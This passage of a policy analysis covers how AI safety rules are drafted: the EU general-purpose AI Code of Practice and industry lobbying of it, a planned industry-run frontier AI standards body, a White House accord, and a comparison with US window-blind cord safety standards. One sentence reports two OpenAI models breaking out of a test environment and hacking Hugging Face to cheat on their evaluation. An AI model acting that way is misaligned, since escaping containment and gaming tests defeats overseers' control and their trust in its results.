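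The participants joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how companies should govern it. Each draft went through the same cycle of online meetings and written comments.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, with two weeks for comments, and received 354 responses. The second followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January, so small organisations had to read and answer a long technical document over the Christmas holidays. The third appeared on 11 March 2025, about a month late. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May and delivered the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

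Model providers took part in all of this and also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The invitees included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as European firms such as Mistral.

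### The complaint about privileged access

The other 350 or so organisations had much less opportunity to contribute. For working group meetings, they submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react only with emojis. They sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up to find allies.

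Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. They got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organisation Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a June 2025 opinion article in Tech Policy Press, said that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

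Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers in the plenary, but having a question selected by popular vote among hundreds of participants is a poor substitute for spending an afternoon with the drafters.

The Commission said it consulted providers separately because they are the "main addressees" of the code. This is a fair reason, since only providers know, for example, whether they can run a certain test halfway through training. But it does not explain why the other participants could not see what the providers had said. The Commission said it was ensuring transparency about the workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the promised minutes. The Commission had not answered the two groups' questions when the groups published their findings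 in April 2025.

In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they were trying to make the process as open as possible and stressed that the AI Office had selected them for their independence, including the absence of financial interests. The critics complained about conflicts of interest among the consultants who supported the AI Office, not the chairs. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that, by June 2025, the two groups were taking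 the matter to the European Ombudsman.

Some organisations left, including Reporters Without Borders, which had wanted the code to address deepfakes, propaganda and false information from chatbots. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence would let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result. Threatening to leave gave these organisations little influence, because the code could go ahead without a group like Reporters Without Borders but needed the companies' signatures to work.

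### Four demands, draft by draft

Unlike JTC 21, the chairs published every draft, and in the second they added boxes explaining what they had changed and who had objected. Readers can therefore follow individual demands through the process.

| Demand | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | "Sufficient" outside testing | Required in specified cases, with an exemption if no qualified assessor can be found | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe or no assessor can be found | Required unless the model is at least as safe as an existing one or no evaluator can be found |
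| Checks for large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Moved to a list of risks for potential consideration | Providers must consider fundamental rights when identifying risks, but discrimination is not on the mandatory list |
| Publication of safety reports | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summaries only, and only where necessary |
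| Protection of whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | Detailed duties for firms with more than 50 staff | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder of how to contact the AI Office | Listed among examples of a healthy risk culture |

All four demands were already in the first draft. Public-interest groups may have put them there through the consultation, but the chairs may equally have drawn them from the Act and their own views. After November 2024, the groups mostly defended existing clauses, and it is hard to prove that a clause survived because they defended it.

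**Independent evaluation** survived the drafting process best. The chairs recorded that some participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified assessors and that the measure could turn into a system of prior approval. The chairs responded by specifying when a provider needs an outside assessment and clarifying that the provider may disagree with the assessor's conclusions. Under the final text, a provider must search for assessors early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. If it finds none suitable, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Safety researchers had argued for outside testing, but so had some of the code's drafters, so it is difficult to credit the participants with the result.

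The discrimination clause offers the clearest evidence of influence, and it points first to the companies. Google and Microsoft sent member states confidential papers asking, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. Providers would have had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest pointed out that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. The chairs also had a legal reason to make the change, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced models, and older software can discriminate too. But the request was so specific, and the change followed so soon, that the lobbying probably helped.

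Civil society organisations protested in an open letter. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to express "grave concern" that the drafts were watering it down. The final text reversed some of this weakening. Every provider must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also consider a wider set of possible risks, including those to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and decide whether any of them is systemic for its model, though it can conclude that none is.

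In the IAPP news report *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament, said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, while the providers had "obtained important concessions". He had an interest in claiming success, but the sequence of drafts fits his account. Rights groups had raised the same objection for months from inside the working groups, but the text moved back towards their position only after people with political authority over the Commission took up the objection.

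The commitments on publication were weakened the most between the first draft and the final text. The first draft committed companies to publishing their safety frameworks, which set out how they manage risk, and their reports on individual models, except for details that would increase risk and commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good. Under the final text, companies give the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only if publication is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They don't have to publish a report on a model that is at least as safe as an existing reference model. An outside group that reads only a summary has little chance of spotting a test that the company left out, though there are good reasons to withhold some details, such as how a safeguard against weapons questions works.

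The second draft expanded the whistleblower clause at the request of various stakeholders, spelling out duties from EU whistleblowing law such as acknowledging a report within seven days. By July 2025, the clause had been cut back, and protection from retaliation was just one example of how a company might show that it takes risk seriously. Employees lost less than this suggests, because the EU law applies whether or not the code repeats it.

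The same boxes describe smaller changes that weakened the code. In the first draft, companies would have sent their safety reports to the AI Office before releasing a model. Providers feared that this implied a need for approval, so the second draft made the report due at release and only encouraged companies to share it two weeks earlier. The commitment to report near-misses, where a serious incident almost happened, also became an encouragement.

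### Safety researchers and rights groups

People who worry about loss of control over AI and people who worry about discrimination both complained that companies had too much access. A representative of an AI governance non-profit said Big Tech had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said the Commission's business-friendly approach disproportionately benefited the largest companies.

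They differed over which dangers the code should put first. The mandatory list closely matched safety researchers' concerns about weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Van der Geest objected that risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment had ended up in a second, optional tier. Google and Microsoft had asked for this demotion in their papers, but the available evidence does not show that safety groups did. Still, safety researchers could accept a short mandatory list more easily than Article 19 could, because their priorities were on it.

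The difference also affects enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which works on managing risks from advanced AI, argued in 2026 that the AI Office should concentrate its small staff on the few providers developing the most capable models. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control. This advice is sensible if the worst harms come from the most capable models. It is less helpful to someone wrongly refused a benefit, because a less capable model can do that damage if enough agencies use it.

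Copyright divided the participants in another way. The AI governance representative said the companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. The European Writers' Council wanted companies to name each work they had used for training, so that authors could complain or check whether a company had respected their refusal to allow this use. The council spoke for people whom AI companies had directly affected, but who also had a financial claim against those companies.

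None of these groups had a mandate from the public as a whole. The writers' organisation was the most clearly accountable because it had members, but it also had the narrowest constituency. Article 19 acted for people who suffer censorship or discrimination, most of whom have never heard of the code. Safety researchers spoke for the largest group, since a pandemic or an attack on the power grid could hurt anyone. But potential victims of a future disaster can't organise or correct the experts who speak for them.

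The safety researchers' case became harder to call speculative in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Rights groups could already point to biased AI in European welfare systems, which journalists had documented.

Both groups therefore represented part of the affected public, and neither had the standing to decide that the other's part should come second. The elected lawmakers had a better claim to decide, and their definition of systemic risk includes both safety and fundamental rights without ranking them. Under that definition, a code that required checks for one and left the other to the provider's judgement was harder to justify than a code that covered both, even if the tests for discrimination needed to be simpler.

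### Who signed, and who did not

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board confirmed that it was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer was on the list.

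Meta refused to sign the code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, and later concessions did not persuade it. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Regulators may look more closely at companies that do this, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The threat not to sign was therefore weaker than it seemed during the drafting, and the chairs and the Commission could perhaps have conceded less.

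Public-interest groups have a smaller role in applying the code than they had in writing it. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. Only model providers can sign, so Article 19 and consumer organisations cannot be members. If the taskforce settles what counts as a "necessary" publication, the companies will take part in that decision without the people who wanted the reports.

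### Enforcement in 2026

The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2027 to comply.

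The AI Office is small for this job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission official in late July, the office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission wanted 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission in an open letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", while President Trump was threatening the EU over fines on American companies.

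The AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August by sending providers requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December analysis by the lawyer Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The office can use such requests to find out whether a company carried out the outside evaluation it promised, but the answers do not automatically become public.

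People outside the companies now have some ways to raise concerns. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for anyone who believes that the provider of an AI system supervised by the EU AI Office has broken the Act, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and a third channel for companies that build on the models. The complaint tool covers systems such as chatbots, and only the companies building on a model have a dedicated route for complaints about the model itself. A rights group that suspects a provider of ignoring discrimination would therefore do best to complain about a product that the same company sells. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that complainants also have to identify themselves so that the office can assess whether they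 have standing.

No revised code appears to have been published by early December 2026, although the AI Office is supposed to review the code regularly. The European Commission has instead been publishing interpretations of the existing code. In October, its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk among their managers and staff, and gave them a detailed checklist.

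It is too early to say whether the four demands have changed what companies do. Several signatories were publishing safety frameworks and inviting outside testers before the code existed, and the first draft referred to the "common practice" of publishing documents about new models. The best evidence that the code made a difference would be a reluctant provider commissioning an outside evaluation because the AI Office asked for it, or examining discrimination that it would otherwise have ignored.

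## Frontier AI companies' plan for their own standards authority

Companies had more access than anyone else to the drafters of the European code, but they did not write it. In the United States, three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now plan to set the safety standards for the most capable models themselves. They hope to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. No draft standard has appeared, so nobody can yet trace how the body would handle a public demand, but the disclosed parts of the plan show that outsiders would have few opportunities to make one.

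### From an essay to an industry plan

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

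Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first voluntarily submit their models to a new body up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The labs would be consulted on the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown.

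Industry would provide most of the funding. In the essay, Hassabis proposed board seats for independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with seats for industry and government and an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Neither version mentions consumers or workers.

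Hassabis did see a role for the public on questions about values and the future economy, which he wrote "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he kept these questions apart from the standards body's technical work. That separation is hard to maintain. A test can measure how much a model helps an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, but someone still has to decide how much help is too much. On a similar question, Sam Altman of OpenAI recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, an objection that applies equally to a Turing Award winner.

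For a time, the plan seemed likely to come with federal supervision. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a White House version in which the SEC would oversee the new body. The administration drafted an executive order but never issued it. The fullest account is 李's summary of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to this summary, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says only that the order lacked support inside the administration.

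The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies kept Hassabis's idea of an industry-funded body but went ahead without the federal supervision he had included.

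### What the companies have disclosed

According to 李, the authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how the labs should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily
- certifying independent auditors

The authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The working group had not settled whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources for the job. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later. It had not decided who could become a member.

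The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached some of these people. Several have experience in public office or independent testing, but none of the reported candidates comes from a consumer organisation or a trade union.

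As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a board, a budget or any seats for the public. With the launch only weeks or months away, they have probably already decided some of these matters.

### How the plan compares with FINRA

FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, under which FINRA operates, requires at least one director to represent investors and the companies that issue securities. Public governors must have no significant business ties to a broker, but they are appointed by the board, not elected by investors, whereas member firms elect most of the industry governors. The public majority is therefore better evidence of independence from brokers than of accountability to investors. That independence can also weaken. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July Council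 on Foreign Relations article by two former government AI officials and a colleague, mentions concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest over time.

Investors get more protection from the way FINRA makes rules. FINRA must file each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes the text and invites anyone to comment, usually for 21 days. The SEC can approve the change only if it is consistent with the 1934 Act, which requires FINRA's rules to protect investors and the public interest. Some routine changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them, and it can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. An investor group that loses an argument inside FINRA can therefore repeat it to the SEC, a public authority with the power to act on it.

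Appeals mostly serve the industry. A broker whom FINRA disciplines can appeal to an internal council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. An investor who thinks FINRA was too lenient with a broker has no equivalent right. However, a person harmed by an SEC order approving a rule can ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority plan |
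|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly fees from member firms | Mostly industry | The AI labs; amounts not disclosed |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry | Independent majority of technical experts | Not disclosed |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, but no approving agency named | No government oversight |
| Public comment | Yes, through the SEC | None described | Not disclosed |
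| Appeal | Internal council, SEC, federal court | None described | Not disclosed |
| Enforcement | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US release | Not disclosed |

The companies could still add a public majority and a comment period before the launch, but they cannot create their own equivalent of the SEC. Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the AI authority is unlikely to have a similar overseer. Without one, the body that rejected a comment would also make the final decision on it, and the companies could abolish the comment procedure whenever it became inconvenient.

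A single brokerage has limited power over FINRA because FINRA has thousands of members. The AI authority would have only three founders, so if one threatened to leave, the other two would have a strong reason to give way.

FINRA has many critics despite SEC oversight, and a public majority on its board evidently does not guarantee strict enforcement. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and that its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett considers its fines so low that some large firms would rather pay them than comply. In 2022, FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA did not use the label in the first year, although at least 13 firms seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises on securities lawsuits, so it isn't a neutral observer, but its count rests on public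 records.

### The White House accord

While the companies were planning their authority, the White House asked them for promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The one-page accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies also promised to stop their systems from hacking into other systems. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

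One clause encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Competitors that agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, and the labs had called this the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. Austin reads the clause as "a soft antitrust waiver". But the clause has no legal force, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, was already investigating several signatories for possible harm to consumers. The administration can tolerate the standards it likes and threaten to prosecute over the others. Since it wants faster AI development, a standard that slowed development would carry more legal risk, even if most of the public supported it.

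On the day of the signing, Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. He did not say who might sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He does not appear to have created the board since. Five days after the signing, he instead announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Clayton once chaired the SEC, so he knows how a federal agency supervises a self-regulatory body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that he will implicitly allow the companies to set up such a body.

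### Who writes the minimum standards

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

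The White House did not say who would write the minimum standards. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the signatories "committed to having in place" the standards, which suggests that each company writes its own. They could also agree on a common text at the regular meetings the accord encourages. The planned authority would be an obvious place to do this, since one of its tasks is to turn voluntary promises into practice, but Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are not among its founders.

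The announcement mentions no consultation on the text. Each company would write or negotiate its own requirements, choose the auditor and have its own directors review the result. The directors on the review committee may be independent of management, but they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. If an auditor finds that the minimum standards are too weak, the published commitments do not oblige the company to tell anyone outside it.

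The best prospect for outside groups is the task force. When Trump announced it, he said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). His list did not include trade unions. Outreach may lead to a meeting, but it does not give anyone a right to see a draft or receive an answer.

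The timing makes it even less useful. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February, about two weeks after the minimum standards are due. A consumer group that persuaded the task force in its last month would be asking the companies to revise standards they had already finished.

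The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists its three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Discrimination, privacy and jobs might fit under accountability, but none is listed separately. One of the vice chairs is building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and similar problems to the government, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The authority plans to write its own rules for reporting incidents. The public does not know whether it would see the reports under either scheme.

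### The case for letting companies lead

Speed is the companies' best argument, and the delays in JTC 21 support it. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be running within months and to update its tests perhaps every quarter. A cyberattack test that took five years to negotiate would be designed for models that nobody used any more.

Companies would also gain some predictability. In June 2026, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Axios reported that Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". Known tests with known consequences would have been better for both Anthropic and the public, which could not judge whether the order or its withdrawal was justified.

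The labs have much of the expertise as well. The July article for the Council on Foreign Relations says that the ability to test frontier models has increasingly moved into private firms, and that a public body paying civil service salaries would struggle to win it back. An industry-funded body could pay for staff and computing power without waiting for Congress. But even if the companies' engineers are needed to design a test, someone else could decide what counts as a pass.

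There are good reasons to keep some test results from an open committee. Only the labs can give access to their unreleased models, and a public description of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But these reasons do not favour a purely private body. OpenAI's own *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that the government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that "no private company can replicate". A few public representatives with security clearance could also read confidential material on behalf of others. They would have trouble explaining their decisions to the groups they represented, but so would the company's experts.

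There is also a political argument for the plan. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected licensing for AI, but even David Sacks, the president's adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, saw merit in Hassabis's idea. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation the United States will get under this administration. A weak common standard could still be better than none, provided it does not become an excuse for refusing a stronger one later.

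### What the critics object to

Some of the loudest objections come from other companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI firm Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He argues that everyone accepts the need for guardrails, and that the disagreement is about who drafts the rules, who can take part and whom the rules protect. Cohere competes with the authority's three founders. Giving Gomez a seat would make the authority fairer to small developers, but it would not represent the people their systems affect. Open-source developers also worry that a standard could keep them out of the market.

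A second objection concerns what the authority would choose to measure. The October article for the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that companies left to themselves would concentrate on whether AI can improve itself, whether it has dangerous cyber, biological and chemical skills, and whether people can control it. Groups outside the industry would also measure harm to children and leaks of personal data. Hassabis's list of tests fits this prediction closely. The European code's short list of mandatory risks did too, although rights groups had been able to read and criticise each draft. They could not do that if the new authority published only its finished standards.

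Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the European code, accepts the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wants a clear roadmap to mandatory ones and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Without a date for making the tests mandatory, a company can always argue that the tests it helped design are not yet reliable enough to bind it.

The public favours tighter control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Austin cites another poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. The polls show that people want standards from someone other than the companies, but they don't show what a standard should require or who should speak for the public in writing it.

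### What a federal law could add

Congress has not passed a law to provide the missing supervision, and the lab leaders disagree about how much supervision they want. Amodei prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power from the first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

A bill that created such an agency would give outsiders some rights even if it never mentioned them. When a US agency makes a binding rule, it must normally publish a proposal, consider the comments it receives and explain its decision. People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court. A union or a consumer group could use these rights without a company's invitation.

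The public would not automatically have a role in drafting the technical requirements. The FAA has often taken advice on its rules from a committee that includes pilots' unions and passenger groups as well as airlines and manufacturers, but an AI agency might consult only the labs. A bill could also let the agency adopt the industry's standards instead of writing its own. The public would then be commenting on a text the companies had already agreed on. To prevent this, Congress would have to specify who helps draft the standards, as it did in a small way when it required FINRA to have a director who represents investors.

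## Window blind cords: consumer groups and manufacturers in a US safety standard

The AI companies' planned authority would have no regulator above it. American makers of window blinds also write their own safety standard, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, can impose a binding rule if the standard is too weak. CPSC staff have worked on the standard with manufacturers since 1995 and have published notes from some meetings, so outsiders can see more of what consumer groups asked for than in JTC 21.

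Young children strangle when they put their head through a loop of cord, or wind a loose cord around their neck, and then fall or pull away. A child can lose consciousness within 15 seconds and die in two to three minutes, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022). Strangulation is silent, so a parent in the next room may not notice. CPSC calculated from a baby's neck size that a cord must be longer than 8 inches to strangle a child.

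CPSC reported in *Corded Window Coverings; Request for Comments and Information* (2015) that it knew of an average of about 11 deaths a year among children aged eight and under from 1996 to 2012. From 2009 to 2021, it recorded 100 deaths and 109 near misses, and some of the survivors have permanent brain damage. Deaths averaged about eight a year up to 2018 and six a year after that, but the later figures were incomplete, and CPSC treats all the figures as minimums.

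### When the regulator has to stand back

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, CPSC may not issue a safety standard if a voluntary one would "eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk and the industry is likely to follow it. CPSC must also find that the benefits of its rule bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that the rule is the least burdensome way to adequately reduce the risk.

CPSC accepted that makers of blinds largely followed their own standard, so the dispute was over whether the standard "adequately" reduced the risk of injury. Manufacturers could remove the threat of regulation by tightening the standard just far enough to satisfy CPSC. Consumer groups had to show that the standard was failing, and every new edition made this harder, because a death involving an old blind proves little about blinds made to newer requirements. Manufacturers made this point in 2022,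 when they complained that CPSC's data did not give the age of the blinds involved.

### Who wrote the standard and who voted

The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) drafts the standard and publishes it through ANSI. It sends each draft to a group of manufacturers, retailers, consumer advocates, test laboratories and public bodies, and two thirds of the group must approve it. ANSI's balance rules apply to that vote, but WCMA decides what the group votes on.

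According to the history CPSC published with its proposed rule in January 2022, its staff wrote to the association in 2001 and 2002 asking for stops on the inner cords that run through a blind and an end to free-hanging cords longer than a baby's neck circumference. The 2002 edition included the stops but still allowed the long cords, which became the main dispute for the next 20 years.

| Edition | Main change | Outside pressure at the time |
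|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Separate cords or a release device instead of joined loops; tension devices to hold continuous loops taut | CPSC staff began working with WCMA in 1995 |
| 2002 | Stops on inner cords | CPSC letters in 2001 and 2002 |
| 2007 | Blinds partly unusable until the tension device is installed | Joint review with CPSC of 79 death investigations, begun in 2002 |
| 2009–10 | Provisional requirements for Roman shades | Retailers' letter and an industry-wide recall in 2009 |
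| 2012 | Tougher tests and warnings | Appeal by US, Canadian and EU authorities in 2010; consumer groups' walkout in 2011 |
| 2018 | No long accessible operating cords on ready-made blinds | Petition in 2013; first step towards a federal rule in 2015 |
| 2022 | No free-hanging cords on made-to-order blinds | Proposed federal rule in January 2022 |

The timing does not prove that the pressure caused each change. Manufacturers also had their own reasons to act, since they would not want to sell a product that kills children.

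### The walkout of 2011

In November 2010, CPSC's chair told a meeting of manufacturers and others that "all regulatory options remain on the table", and asked for a standard that eliminated the hazard and reflected advocates' views (*Opening Remarks WCMA Stakeholders Meeting*, 2010). WCMA had set up six working groups and a steering committee and promised a draft by October 2011. Advocates got seats on the steering committee, and CPSC's *Log of Meeting* (2011) for 31 August lists four of them: Rachel Weintraub of the Consumer Federation of America, Don Mays of Consumers Union, the safety consultant Carol Pollack-Nelson, and Linda Kaiser of Parents for Window Blind Safety.

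They walked out the next day. Pollack-Nelson said the draft did not reflect their input, according to CPSC's notes (2011), and Weintraub said it did not address the hazard from operating cords. Mays called the process unbalanced and said he would ask ANSI to review it. Kaiser said the result after 17 years was unacceptable. In *Consumer Groups Walk Out of Failed Window Covering Standards Process* (2011), the Consumer Federation of America added that WCMA had withheld research it commissioned for the standard. The groups said they could no longer give the process legitimacy.

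Work on the standard continued after the walkout. When the steering committee met again in October, most of the people CPSC listed worked for manufacturers. The 2012 edition added durability tests and stronger warnings but still allowed long accessible cords. CPSC staff had also objected to those cords in a February 2012 letter. Since the association could reject its own regulator's objection, the advocates probably did not fail because of poor arguments or inexperience.

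### The petition and the cordless ready-made blind

Parents for Window Blind Safety then petitioned CPSC for a binding rule in 2013, joined by five consumer organisations, two safety consultancies and a law firm. They wanted CPSC to ban cords wherever a cordless design was feasible and to require that cords be out of children's reach everywhere else. CPSC granted the petition in October 2014 and published the first notice of a possible rule in January 2015.

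WCMA had agreed in August 2014 to start reopening the standard. In August 2016, it committed to the principle that blinds should be cordless or have short or inaccessible cords, with exceptions. By then, IKEA had stopped selling blinds with accessible cords, a change it made at the start of 2016, and the head of an online blinds seller had demanded "cordless or no accessible cords" across the industry, as MRO Magazine's *SelectBlinds.com Responds to WCMA’s June 29 Statement* reported. The consumer groups returned to the negotiations, and the Consumer Federation of America (2016) promised to press for a standard that covered all products.

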